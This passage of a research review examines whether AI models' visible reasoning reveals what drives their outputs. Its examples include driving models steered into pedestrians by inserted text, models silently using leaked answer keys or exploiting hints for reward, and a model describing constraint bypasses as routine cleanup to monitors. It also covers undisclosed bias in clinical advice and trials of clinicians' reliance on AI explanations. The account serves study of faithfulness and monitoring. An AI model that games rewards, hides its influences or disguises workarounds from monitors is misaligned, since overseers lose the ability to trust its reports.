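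Even a slight bend can make the last point of a car's path misleading, because it shifts that point sideways by much more than a nudge would. A car that travels a distance *d* along a curve of radius *R* ends up about *d*²/2*R* to the side of its starting direction. At 36 km/h it covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a curve with a radius of 500 metres, which a driver would hardly notice, carries it about 4 metres sideways, more than the width of a typical lane. The last point can also mislead on a straight road, because a car that swings out around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

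If the last point mostly reflects the road, and roads bend left about as often as right, nudges should match their stated direction about half the time. Both Alpamayo models matched at about that rate. The typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 1 centimetre apart. AutoVLA's were 7 metres apart on the DriveLM scenes, which suggests that its directions were mostly turns at junctions, where the last point is a good guide to direction. Comparing the models may therefore largely mean comparing turns with nudges.

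Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested Alpamayo-R1 on scenes from the same NVIDIA collection and reported that every stated nudge matched the path. Manalu and colleagues, however, found that the same model's path matched its stated direction in 59 of 121 cases. The perfect score is also suspicious because the paper's rules for matching text to path cover stopping, slowing and turning but not nudges.

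Some mismatches are real, however. Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images and had the models write new text and plan new paths. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the object erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The road was identical both times, so a bend can't explain the mismatch. The new texts never described an erased object as still present, so the text did respond to the images, even when the path didn't match it.

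### Why the experiments on Alpamayo-1.5 disagree

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber replaced Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning while the model drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured only speed and distance, not steering. As a check, they used the same method to take out the model's own reasoning and put it back, and the path didn't change.

In a scene with an empty street, the researchers inserted the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane." This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres. A similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and one telling the model to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These results are open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared single plans and the car did not act on the altered ones. In closed-loop tests, the simulated car follows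 each plan, and the model then plans again from the car's new position. When the same false sentence was inserted every time, the car was about 15 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds in the pedestrian case and 20 metres behind in the stationary-car case.

Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road. The car always stopped when it wrote its own text. When they kept inserting a false sentence that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false sentence had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. They conclude that the text can override what the cameras show only when the obstacle doesn't stand out. They also warn that Alpamayo learned from real video, so the simulator's graphics probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence than it would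 have on a real street.

ORION's response to the text was unrelated to the text's meaning. Sentences about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made it drive faster, at over 8 metres per second instead of 6.45. One of its own texts slowed it down, and so did the same words in random order. Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times shortened its planned distance over three seconds by 3.7 metres. Yet its stated intentions matched its speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo-1.5, the match fell to 13% as it approached a stopped car, partly because it was still writing that it should slow down when it was already moving very slowly.

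These findings fit those of Manalu and colleagues better than they first appear to. In both studies, Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text, the earlier Alpamayo-R1 responded more weakly, and ORION did not respond consistently. The effects look much larger in the Uber study mainly because small changes to each plan add up as the car follows them, and because a sentence that stays false for six seconds is a harsher test than one false plan. Manalu and colleagues edited only the justification that follows ORION's recommended action, which might have made the text seem less important than it was. However, Nguyen and colleagues replaced everything ORION wrote and still found no sensible response.

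*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the conflicting result. It replaced models' reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and hid different inputs, such as the images, to see what the path depended on. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same in every combination. The test used a single scene, so it can't contradict an average over hundreds. The Uber results suggest that replacing the reasoning would have no effect in a scene with an obvious obstacle.

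An obvious obstacle can't be the whole explanation if the path stayed the same even with the images hidden. The car's recent motion might have determined the path, for example if it was driving steadily along a straight road. The method of inserting the text could also matter. Alpamayo's action expert, the component that draws the path, uses the first component's stored internal state rather than the words themselves. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt that state from the new text, one word fragment at a time. An edit that changed the words but left the old state in place would have no effect on any model with this design, even one that normally relied heavily on its reasoning. To rule out that possibility, researchers need to show that some sentence can change the path in the same set-up.

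Chembu and colleagues also make a broader claim, that language and planning are "statistically decoupled". Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about cause and effect in traffic had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the paths (*r* = −0.1). This doesn't show whether any one model's path depends on its own text. Even if one model had good answers and poor paths and another had the reverse, the text could still control the path in both.

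### Models that drive as well without the text

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the same model on about 50,000 driving scenes, some with written reasoning and some without. In an open-loop test of the paths over three seconds, the version that wrote its reasoning and a version that gave only the path both scored 92.6. When the researchers removed the text record of the car's speed, recent positions and route, the score of a version that wrote reasoning fell to 54.6.

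They conclude that the models plan from that record and write the reasoning as a by-product. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show what one model does with its own text. The paper does include a direct test, though it may have been added later. The researchers replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. They also mirrored the car's recent motion, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for going one way but planned a path the other way.

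One result casts doubt on the scoring. A version that received no images scored 92.9, slightly more than the versions that received them. Most cars keep roughly the same motion over three seconds, so a model can score well by extending the recent motion. The test therefore can't detect the value of images, and it may be unable to detect the value of reasoning for the same reason. The mirrored motion is better evidence, because there the text and the path went in opposite directions.

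Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. While producing the path, the model's last layer gave 27% of its attention to the typed record, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. Attention doesn't prove influence, but the 19% share casts some doubt on the conclusion that the reasoning plays no part.

### When the model writes "stop" and keeps going

Mayumu and colleagues examined 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1, three for each of 100 recorded scenes, and found an average consistency of 48.3% between the model's written reasoning and its path. In 37.9% of the cases where the model wrote that the car would stop, the path failed their test for a stop, which requires a speed below 0.5 metres per second by the end of the 6.4-second path. A car braking gently from 50 km/h would still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second at that point, so it would count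 as a failure even though it was stopping as stated. Some of the failures are probably of this kind.

The average is hard to interpret because the study counts 78 mismatches, at most 26% of the outputs, but rates 53.3% of the outputs as having low consistency. Perhaps outputs with no clear claim about the manoeuvre also received low scores. If so, the share of outright contradictions is close to the 26% that Yu and colleagues found by hand in the later model.

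The study also reports that the text missed nearby pedestrians in 94 of 282 outputs. It counted anyone up to 15 metres to the side and 30 metres ahead of or behind the car as nearby, including people on the pavement whom the car had no reason to react to. Chembu and colleagues use a better method, which separates things that affect the car now, such as a green light, from things that soon could, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and things that are merely visible. A single sentence of reasoning can't mention everything, but an investigator would want to know whether it left out something that was affecting the car.

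Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. In 14.3% of cases the path changed but the text didn't. They call these silent failures, because nobody reading the text could tell that anything had happened. In another 83.4% both changed, which they count as faithful. Neither figure means much without a comparison, since the model wrote different explanations for 88 of the 100 scenes when only the random seed changed. If the text varies that much by chance, a change in both text and path isn't evidence that one explains the other.

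### Shortening or dropping the text

Developers are shortening or dropping the reasoning text so that cars can react faster, while researchers are still trying to find out how it affects the manoeuvre. How much is lost by cutting the text depends on how much influence it has.

If the reasoning text has as little influence as it seems to have in AutoVLA, removing it would lose a convenient label but little information about what caused the manoeuvre. In a model like Alpamayo-1.5, the text can affect what the car does, for better or worse. Removing it there would prevent a false sentence from leading the car into a pedestrian, as happened in simulation, but investigators could no longer edit the text and rerun the model.

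A model that generates reasoning text only in difficult scenes may produce none in some of the scenes investigators care about, because it has to detect the difficulty first. If it misses a child between two parked cars, it will treat the scene as easy, and there may be no text from the seconds before the crash.

Instead of text, some of the models in the survey by Tang and colleagues produce a picture of how the scene will look in a moment, or draw boxes around the objects that affect the next manoeuvre. An engineer can check these against the video more precisely than a sentence, because a box has a position and a size. Pictures and boxes still need the same tests as text, since a model can draw a box around a cyclist and then plan its path from something else.

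### What would settle the dispute

All of these experiments used research models on recorded or simulated roads, so they can't show whether the text in a commercial car affects its driving. A carmaker may add separate software that brakes for obstacles whatever the model writes. Running the same tests on a commercial car requires access to its software, which in practice only the manufacturer or an investigator with legal powers has.

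Researchers could settle the disagreement over the research models by using one method throughout. Each model would run on the kind of images it learned from, which means real video for Alpamayo-1.5 and the CARLA simulator for ORION. Researchers would first reinsert each model's own text to check that the method itself changes nothing, then insert a paraphrase, a reversed decision about speed and a reversed decision about steering. They would measure movement along and across the lane separately and record its direction, so that speeding up at the word "stop" is not counted as following the text. They would report results for each scene, sorted by how clearly the obstacle stands out, and repeat some scenes in closed loop, both with a sentence that is false only once and with one that stays false.

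In all these studies, however, the inserted sentences came from the researchers, while on the road the mistakes would be the car's own. Researchers could start by correcting the 50 unreliable texts that Yu and colleagues collected, such as the one that placed a vehicle in the wrong lane, and seeing whether the path became safer. If it usually did, engineers could prevent some crashes by catching false sentences. If the path stayed the same, they would do better to look for the fault in the images or the motion record.

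## Whether visible reasoning reveals biased or improper conduct

Orderly visible reasoning may hide conduct a reader would reject, such as using information without authorisation, gaming a target, or giving a patient different advice because of her race or income. An engineer can check a driving model's statement about a vehicle's lane against the video, but she has no statement to check if the model leaves something out. How often the text reveals such conduct depends on the model, the kind of conduct and which text the reader sees.

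### Stolen answers and gamed scores

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They ran a hint test on multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. Three were fairly innocent: someone's opinion, the model's own earlier answer, and a visual pattern that pointed to one option. The other three were things a model arguably shouldn't use: an answer key in the question's metadata, code that gave away the grading, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

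Chen and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning, which led it to exploit such hints for reward. According to *Lie to Me*, the model disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Similarly, a hospital agent scored on how quickly patients leave might learn to recommend early discharge and give ordinary clinical reasons each time.

*Lie to Me* repeated the hint test on 12 downloadable reasoning models, most of them newer. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted disclosure poorly. The results also depended on the judging method. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

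| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion is probably so wide because nearly every text mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the opinion as a reason for the answer. Even a bare mention would be useful to a doctor, since it tells her what to ask about.

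DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from differences in the tests rather than from models becoming more open. The hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit. The one about unauthorised access even told the model to use the information, so a model that mentioned it wasn't being especially candid.

Models also seem to disclose suspicious-looking cues more readily than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Similarly, in the medical hint tests, none of the explanations that Afolabi and colleagues collected mentioned a correct hint. A doctor's passing suggestion of a drug doesn't look like misconduct, so a model may be influenced by it without saying so.

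Readers who see only the reply learn far less. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the reply in 55.4% of them, and in neither in 11.8%. *Lie to Me* describes the models as suppressing the hint, but they were instructed to select exactly one answer, and a very short reply leaves out good reasons as well as bad ones. Whatever the reason for the omission, a hospital would not see the hint if its provider withheld the raw reasoning.

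Asking a model afterwards what influenced its output often fails to reveal the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting passages into models' reasoning reliably changed their outputs, but the models rarely acknowledged this when asked. Qwen3-235B acknowledged the influence 17.9% of the time when the inserted passage was extreme, and more often when it was plausible.

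### Whether an omitted hint is a fault

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that omits a hint may simply be incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer.

Their best evidence concerns reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a professor's hint but that never mentioned the professor. They placed this reasoning after the original question, with the hint removed, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became:

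Indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the reasoning written without it)

The effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and the researchers found similar effects in several tests of larger models. The reasoning text therefore partly influenced the answers, even though it didn't mention the professor.

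Evidence that visible reasoning affects a model's answer is a good reason to doubt that it is always an afterthought, but doesn't show that it reveals improper influence. Suppose the doctor's remark about nitrofurantoin leads a model to dwell on the dangers of the other antibiotics, and that reasoning then leads it to choose nitrofurantoin. The reasoning affects the choice, but a reader still can't tell that the doctor's remark prompted it.

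Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at 16 responses for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They interpret the steady rise as a sign that the model's reports are incomplete rather than only occasionally candid. But any model that sometimes mentions the hint will show a rise. If each response mentions it with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 13%, the chance is 89% for 16 responses. A doctor normally reads one response, which at that rate would not mention the hint 87% of the time.

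Extra responses made little difference in most models when the hint was hidden in metadata, though Qwen-3-32B was an exception. Of all their hints, this one was the most like a leaked answer key. They acknowledge that the judge that decided whether a text mentioned a hint was also weak. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned one, and it found only 31% of those that did. The findings of their other tests held when they repeated them on texts containing no words from the hint.

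Their objection is a good reason not to treat a disclosure rate of 25% as proof that the other 75% of texts are false. But the text is still an unreliable way to catch misconduct. If a model uses a stolen answer and its text omits this, a hospital can't learn it from the text, whether the text is considered unfaithful or merely incomplete.

### Influences that were already in the question

Hint tests can find only the cues that researchers plant. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for influences among the ordinary facts of a question. They had a language model list those facts, such as the ages of two job candidates, and rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. The tested model then answered each version 50 times. They measured a fact's effect by how much the distribution of answers shifted (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two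 distributions are identical) and compared it with how often the explanations cited the fact. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so it is close to 1 when explanations cite the influential facts and omit the rest.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, citing her problem-solving skills in one explanation. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, citing her age and experience in another. None of the explanations mentioned gender, and each would look reasonable to a hiring manager who saw only one version.

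Visible reasoning can also hide influences other than prejudice. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying the evidence was ambiguous. When the question left out the men's incomes, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help, even though the evidence was no clearer. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages models from judging people by social group. Most readers would approve of the refusal, but the stated reason was misleading because it didn't mention the influence of the men's incomes.

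On 30 medical licensing-exam questions, by contrast, patients' demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and their explanations rarely cited those details, which is consistent with faithfulness. The important omissions involved clinical facts. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted she was fat and refused hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. These models are old and the sample is small. Claude's average faithfulness score was 0.30, with a credible interval of 0.01 to 0.59.

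### Clinical advice that changes with the patient

Whether models treat patients differently at all is disputed. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how the patient was described. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the comparison group. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, lists insurance status, sex, ethnicity and income among the main sources of bias. One of the models, Qwen, more often suggested transferring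 uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

Young and Matthews (2026) found contrary evidence in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which compared 17 models' responses to patients of four races and both sexes. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and differences in rated pain were too small to matter much. Identifying patients only by name, which might get past a model's caution about race, didn't reveal a bias either. They were less certain about opioids, because their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model, the same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

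Part of the disagreement may come from chance. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a clinical agent changed 8.7% of its decisions overall, and 17.9% of those about caution with controlled substances, when researchers ran the same prompt again. An audit that finds different opioid advice for 15% of Black and White patient pairs may therefore have detected only random variation. Chance can't easily explain the results from Omar and colleagues, which also remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but their study examined different decisions. A model could rate pain the same way for every group and still refer too many gay patients for psychiatric assessment.

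These audits compared recommendations, so they don't show whether the models' explanations mentioned race or income. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, did check the stated reasons, but they varied the doctor's identity rather than the patient's. Seven models, mostly small, chose among five fictional family doctors and gave a reason of one or two sentences. A female name raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points. Compared with White names, Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by nearly 3 points and Black names by 1.3. Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the stated reasons, while patient ratings appeared in 57% to 91%.

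A reason that short will naturally leave out a factor that changes one choice in forty. Some of the effect may also come from particular names, because doctors in the same group did better or worse depending on their names. Even so, a regulator who read every reason would have learned almost nothing about the preference for women, which appeared only when the researchers counted choices.

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports that a model judging a patient's risk from clinical notes can misreport whether it used the patient's race. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model told a patient's background may add assumptions about her lifestyle or whether she takes her medicine, even when its answer stays the same. In *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues changed only patients' pronouns and found that GPT-4.1's reasoning shifted in some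 cases. Visible reasoning is well placed to reveal only bias that appears in the text itself, such as an unfounded remark about a patient's habits, which a careful reader might notice.

### Two records that differ in one line

A hypothetical pair of patients shows why reading a single explanation isn't enough. Two 55-year-old men have each had three weeks of chest tightness that starts when they climb stairs and goes away with rest. Their heart tracings and blood tests are normal. Their records are identical except that one man has private insurance and the other has none.

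The model recommends a CT scan of the heart's arteries this week for the insured man, and tablets and a review in six weeks for the uninsured man. It gives the same reasons for both recommendations: the tightness comes with effort, the tests are normal, and the patient needs follow-up but not admission. Every statement is true and compatible with either recommendation. The uninsured man's doctor sees only his record, so she has no reason to suspect that his lack of insurance affected the recommendation.

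A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so a hospital would have to run each record many times, say 50, and count how often the model recommends a scan. Suppose it recommends one 40 times for the insured man and 25 times for the uninsured man. If insurance made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 10 or more in either direction only about one time in twenty, so a gap of 15 is good evidence that insurance matters. If none of the 100 explanations mentions insurance, the hospital has found an undisclosed influence. It still can't tell which explanations left out a real influence. Of the 25 times the model didn't recommend a scan for the uninsured man, ten would probably have happened anyway, and the explanations for those ten read the same as the other 15.

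Avoiding the scan because of its cost might have been defensible. A doctor may well choose a cheaper test for a patient who would have to pay himself, but she would normally discuss this with him, and he could decide to pay for the scan. If the model's visible reasoning had given cost as the reason, she could have had that conversation or overruled the advice, so disclosure would have been valuable even if the advice was reasonable.

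The hospital can run this test on a hosted model without access to its reasoning, but it has to think of every detail that shouldn't matter, including insurance, in order to test for it.

### What a monitor can detect

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) presents a set of tests for programs that monitor AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes and uses these tests. In each test, one model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. In some tests, the monitor has to say whether a planted hint affected the first model's answer. In others, it has to say which steps the first model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether that model cheated on a programming task.

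The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of clean cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In these tests, monitors do much better when they can read the chain of thought than when they see only actions and final answers, and they generally improve as the reasoning gets longer. This supports the claim by Korbak and colleagues that the chain of thought can be a useful warning signal even if it omits a lot.

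Visible reasoning can also become less revealing from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the drop comes from shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty or nearly so. OpenAI says Astra seems to have less need to write out its reasoning, as the necessity argument predicts for a stronger model. The gap was especially wide at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. A hospital that lowers reasoning effort to save time or money may leave a monitor with little to read.

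Two of the tests use health questions. In the one on missing evidence, Astra was about as easy to monitor as Sol when the researchers compared texts of the same length. In the other, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Longer reasoning didn't close that gap. A patient who says she is sure she has Lyme disease might get an answer that favors that diagnosis, with reasoning that appears to be based only on her symptoms.

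In the same test, however, Astra, the newer model, cited the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. Since Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, a monitor should read both the reasoning and the final answers.

In the programming tests, gaming a target could pass for ordinary work. When Sol couldn't complete a task honestly, it tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as routine code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and it reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model may well misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. More generally, training pressure on the reasoning text can make it less revealing.

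All the evidence cited here that visible reasoning can hide misconduct comes from constructed tests, not from medical or driving systems in use. Gillani and Baig do cite a case of bias in deployed software, a widely used American program for selecting patients for extra care that referred too few Black patients. But the program produced scores without written reasons, so the case is not evidence that visible reasoning hides bias.

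Undisclosed bias of this kind would be easy to miss in ordinary practice because a clinic almost never sees two patients who differ in only one respect. Some misconduct in driving is easier to detect. If a car rolls through a stop sign to save time, people can see it happen and the speed record will show it, whatever the model wrote. But if a car braked later for some pedestrians than for others, the bias would be as hard to detect as it was in the model that denied the uninsured man his scan. Engineers would have to test for it in the same way, by running scenes that differ only in the pedestrian and comparing what the car does.

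## Whether visible reasoning helps people catch the system's mistakes

A doctor may reject more bad advice when she can read the model's reasons, even if those reasons are incomplete. But a convincing explanation may also persuade her to accept advice she would otherwise have questioned. Average accuracy may not show which happened, because anyone who blindly follows a model that is usually right can score well. To find out whether people catch mistakes, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model was wrong.

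Testing whether visible reasoning helps people catch mistakes requires a fair comparison, in which two groups get the same advice and only one sees the reasoning. Some trials varied the advice instead. They measure how much harm bad advice does, but they can't show whether reading the reasoning reduces that harm.

### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

The best evidence for visible reasoning comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. One group worked without a model. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification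 for each, or a chain of thought that led to one diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote all of this in its replies, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

| Advice | Average length | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 words | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 209 words | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
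| Chain of thought | 189 words | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and chance could explain any difference whose interval includes zero. The last two columns give ranges because the results differed depending on whether the explanation beside the diagnosis was right or wrong. In the chain-of-thought group, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation, so there is only one figure.

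Radiologists who read a chain of thought did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than the diagnosis-only group (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. However, when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis alone. Those given a list of five diagnoses followed such advice 80% of the time, so the chain of thought reduced over-reliance only compared with the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

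Part of the 7.2 points probably comes from GPT-4 being more accurate when told to explain step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, and 15 when simply told to diagnose the patient. Since radiologists followed right advice about nine times in ten, that one extra case could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points. When the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for whether the advice was right, the chain of thought still raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 65% compared with the diagnosis alone. But when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit. Radiologists got between 89.6% and 95.8% of those cases right, depending on the kind of advice, so the advice was probably right in nearly all of them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a chain of thought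 helps radiologists catch errors.

A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, and the model's remarks about the scan may have helped with that in a way these figures don't measure. The evidence on wrong advice is also limited. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases in the chain-of-thought group, and if the groups were of equal size, about 25 radiologists saw each case, for a total of about 100 answers.

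### Trials that changed only the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

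Physicians who received errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases accounted for the whole gap, the loss was about 28 points on each. The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis was also 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) among physicians who received errors.

The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, or over-reliance. But some of the drop would have occurred without it, because the control group had good help on six cases and the other group on only three. A physician who ignored every wrong recommendation could still have scored lower than the control group. A third group without AI would have shown whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The trial is still a useful warning that training alone doesn't make up for bad recommendations,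 but it didn't compare physicians who saw the model's reasoning with those who didn't.

Neither did *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received the same advice, which contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the other group's (1.4 to 13.9).

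The traffic light gave physicians a second opinion that they could read quickly and that didn't depend on the first model's explanation. The trial doesn't show how the traffic light would compare with a chain of thought. The overall gain could have come from physicians rejecting more wrong advice, accepting more right advice, or both.

### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied the explanations people saw with an image classifier's predictions. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the classifier was right about ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs or a written explanation.

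GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanation to justify a prediction the classifier had already made. The experiment therefore tested the kind of second-model explanation that Rudin objected to, and its results may not carry over to a chain of thought that helps produce the answer.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the classifier was right | Change when it was wrong |
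|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people more likely to follow the classifier whether it was right or wrong. Wrong predictions did more harm with the explanation than with the confidence level alone, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In one case, GPT-4V supported a false diagnosis of melanoma by writing that one half of the mole didn't match the other. The mole was indeed slightly irregular, but a lay person had no way of knowing how much irregularity is normal.

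Even so, average accuracy rose by 7.7 points with the written explanation and 4.8 without it, although Xu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the formats. The explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those figures held at other error rates, the explanation would raise average accuracy whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully report that explanations make users more accurate, even though they make users worse at catching mistakes. The average also counts all errors equally, although mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole could kill someone. Most of the improvement from AI help came from recognising harmless moles.

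In a second study, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI predictions raised this by 25.8 points on their own and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

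Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article on the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August, describes expertise as a "firewall". But physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one has deferred to the model, but her accuracy stays the same. To measure deference, the study would have needed to count how often physicians adopted the wrong prediction, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

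Medical students did the same task and seemed more deferential than the physicians, which supports the idea that experience protects people from deferring to a mistaken AI. Xu and colleagues classified participants as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. That definition also includes people who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong on their own, so the students' lack of skill may explain part of the gap.

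One clear benefit of the written explanations was that physicians' confidence became a better guide to their accuracy, which can help them decide when to ask a specialist. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI.

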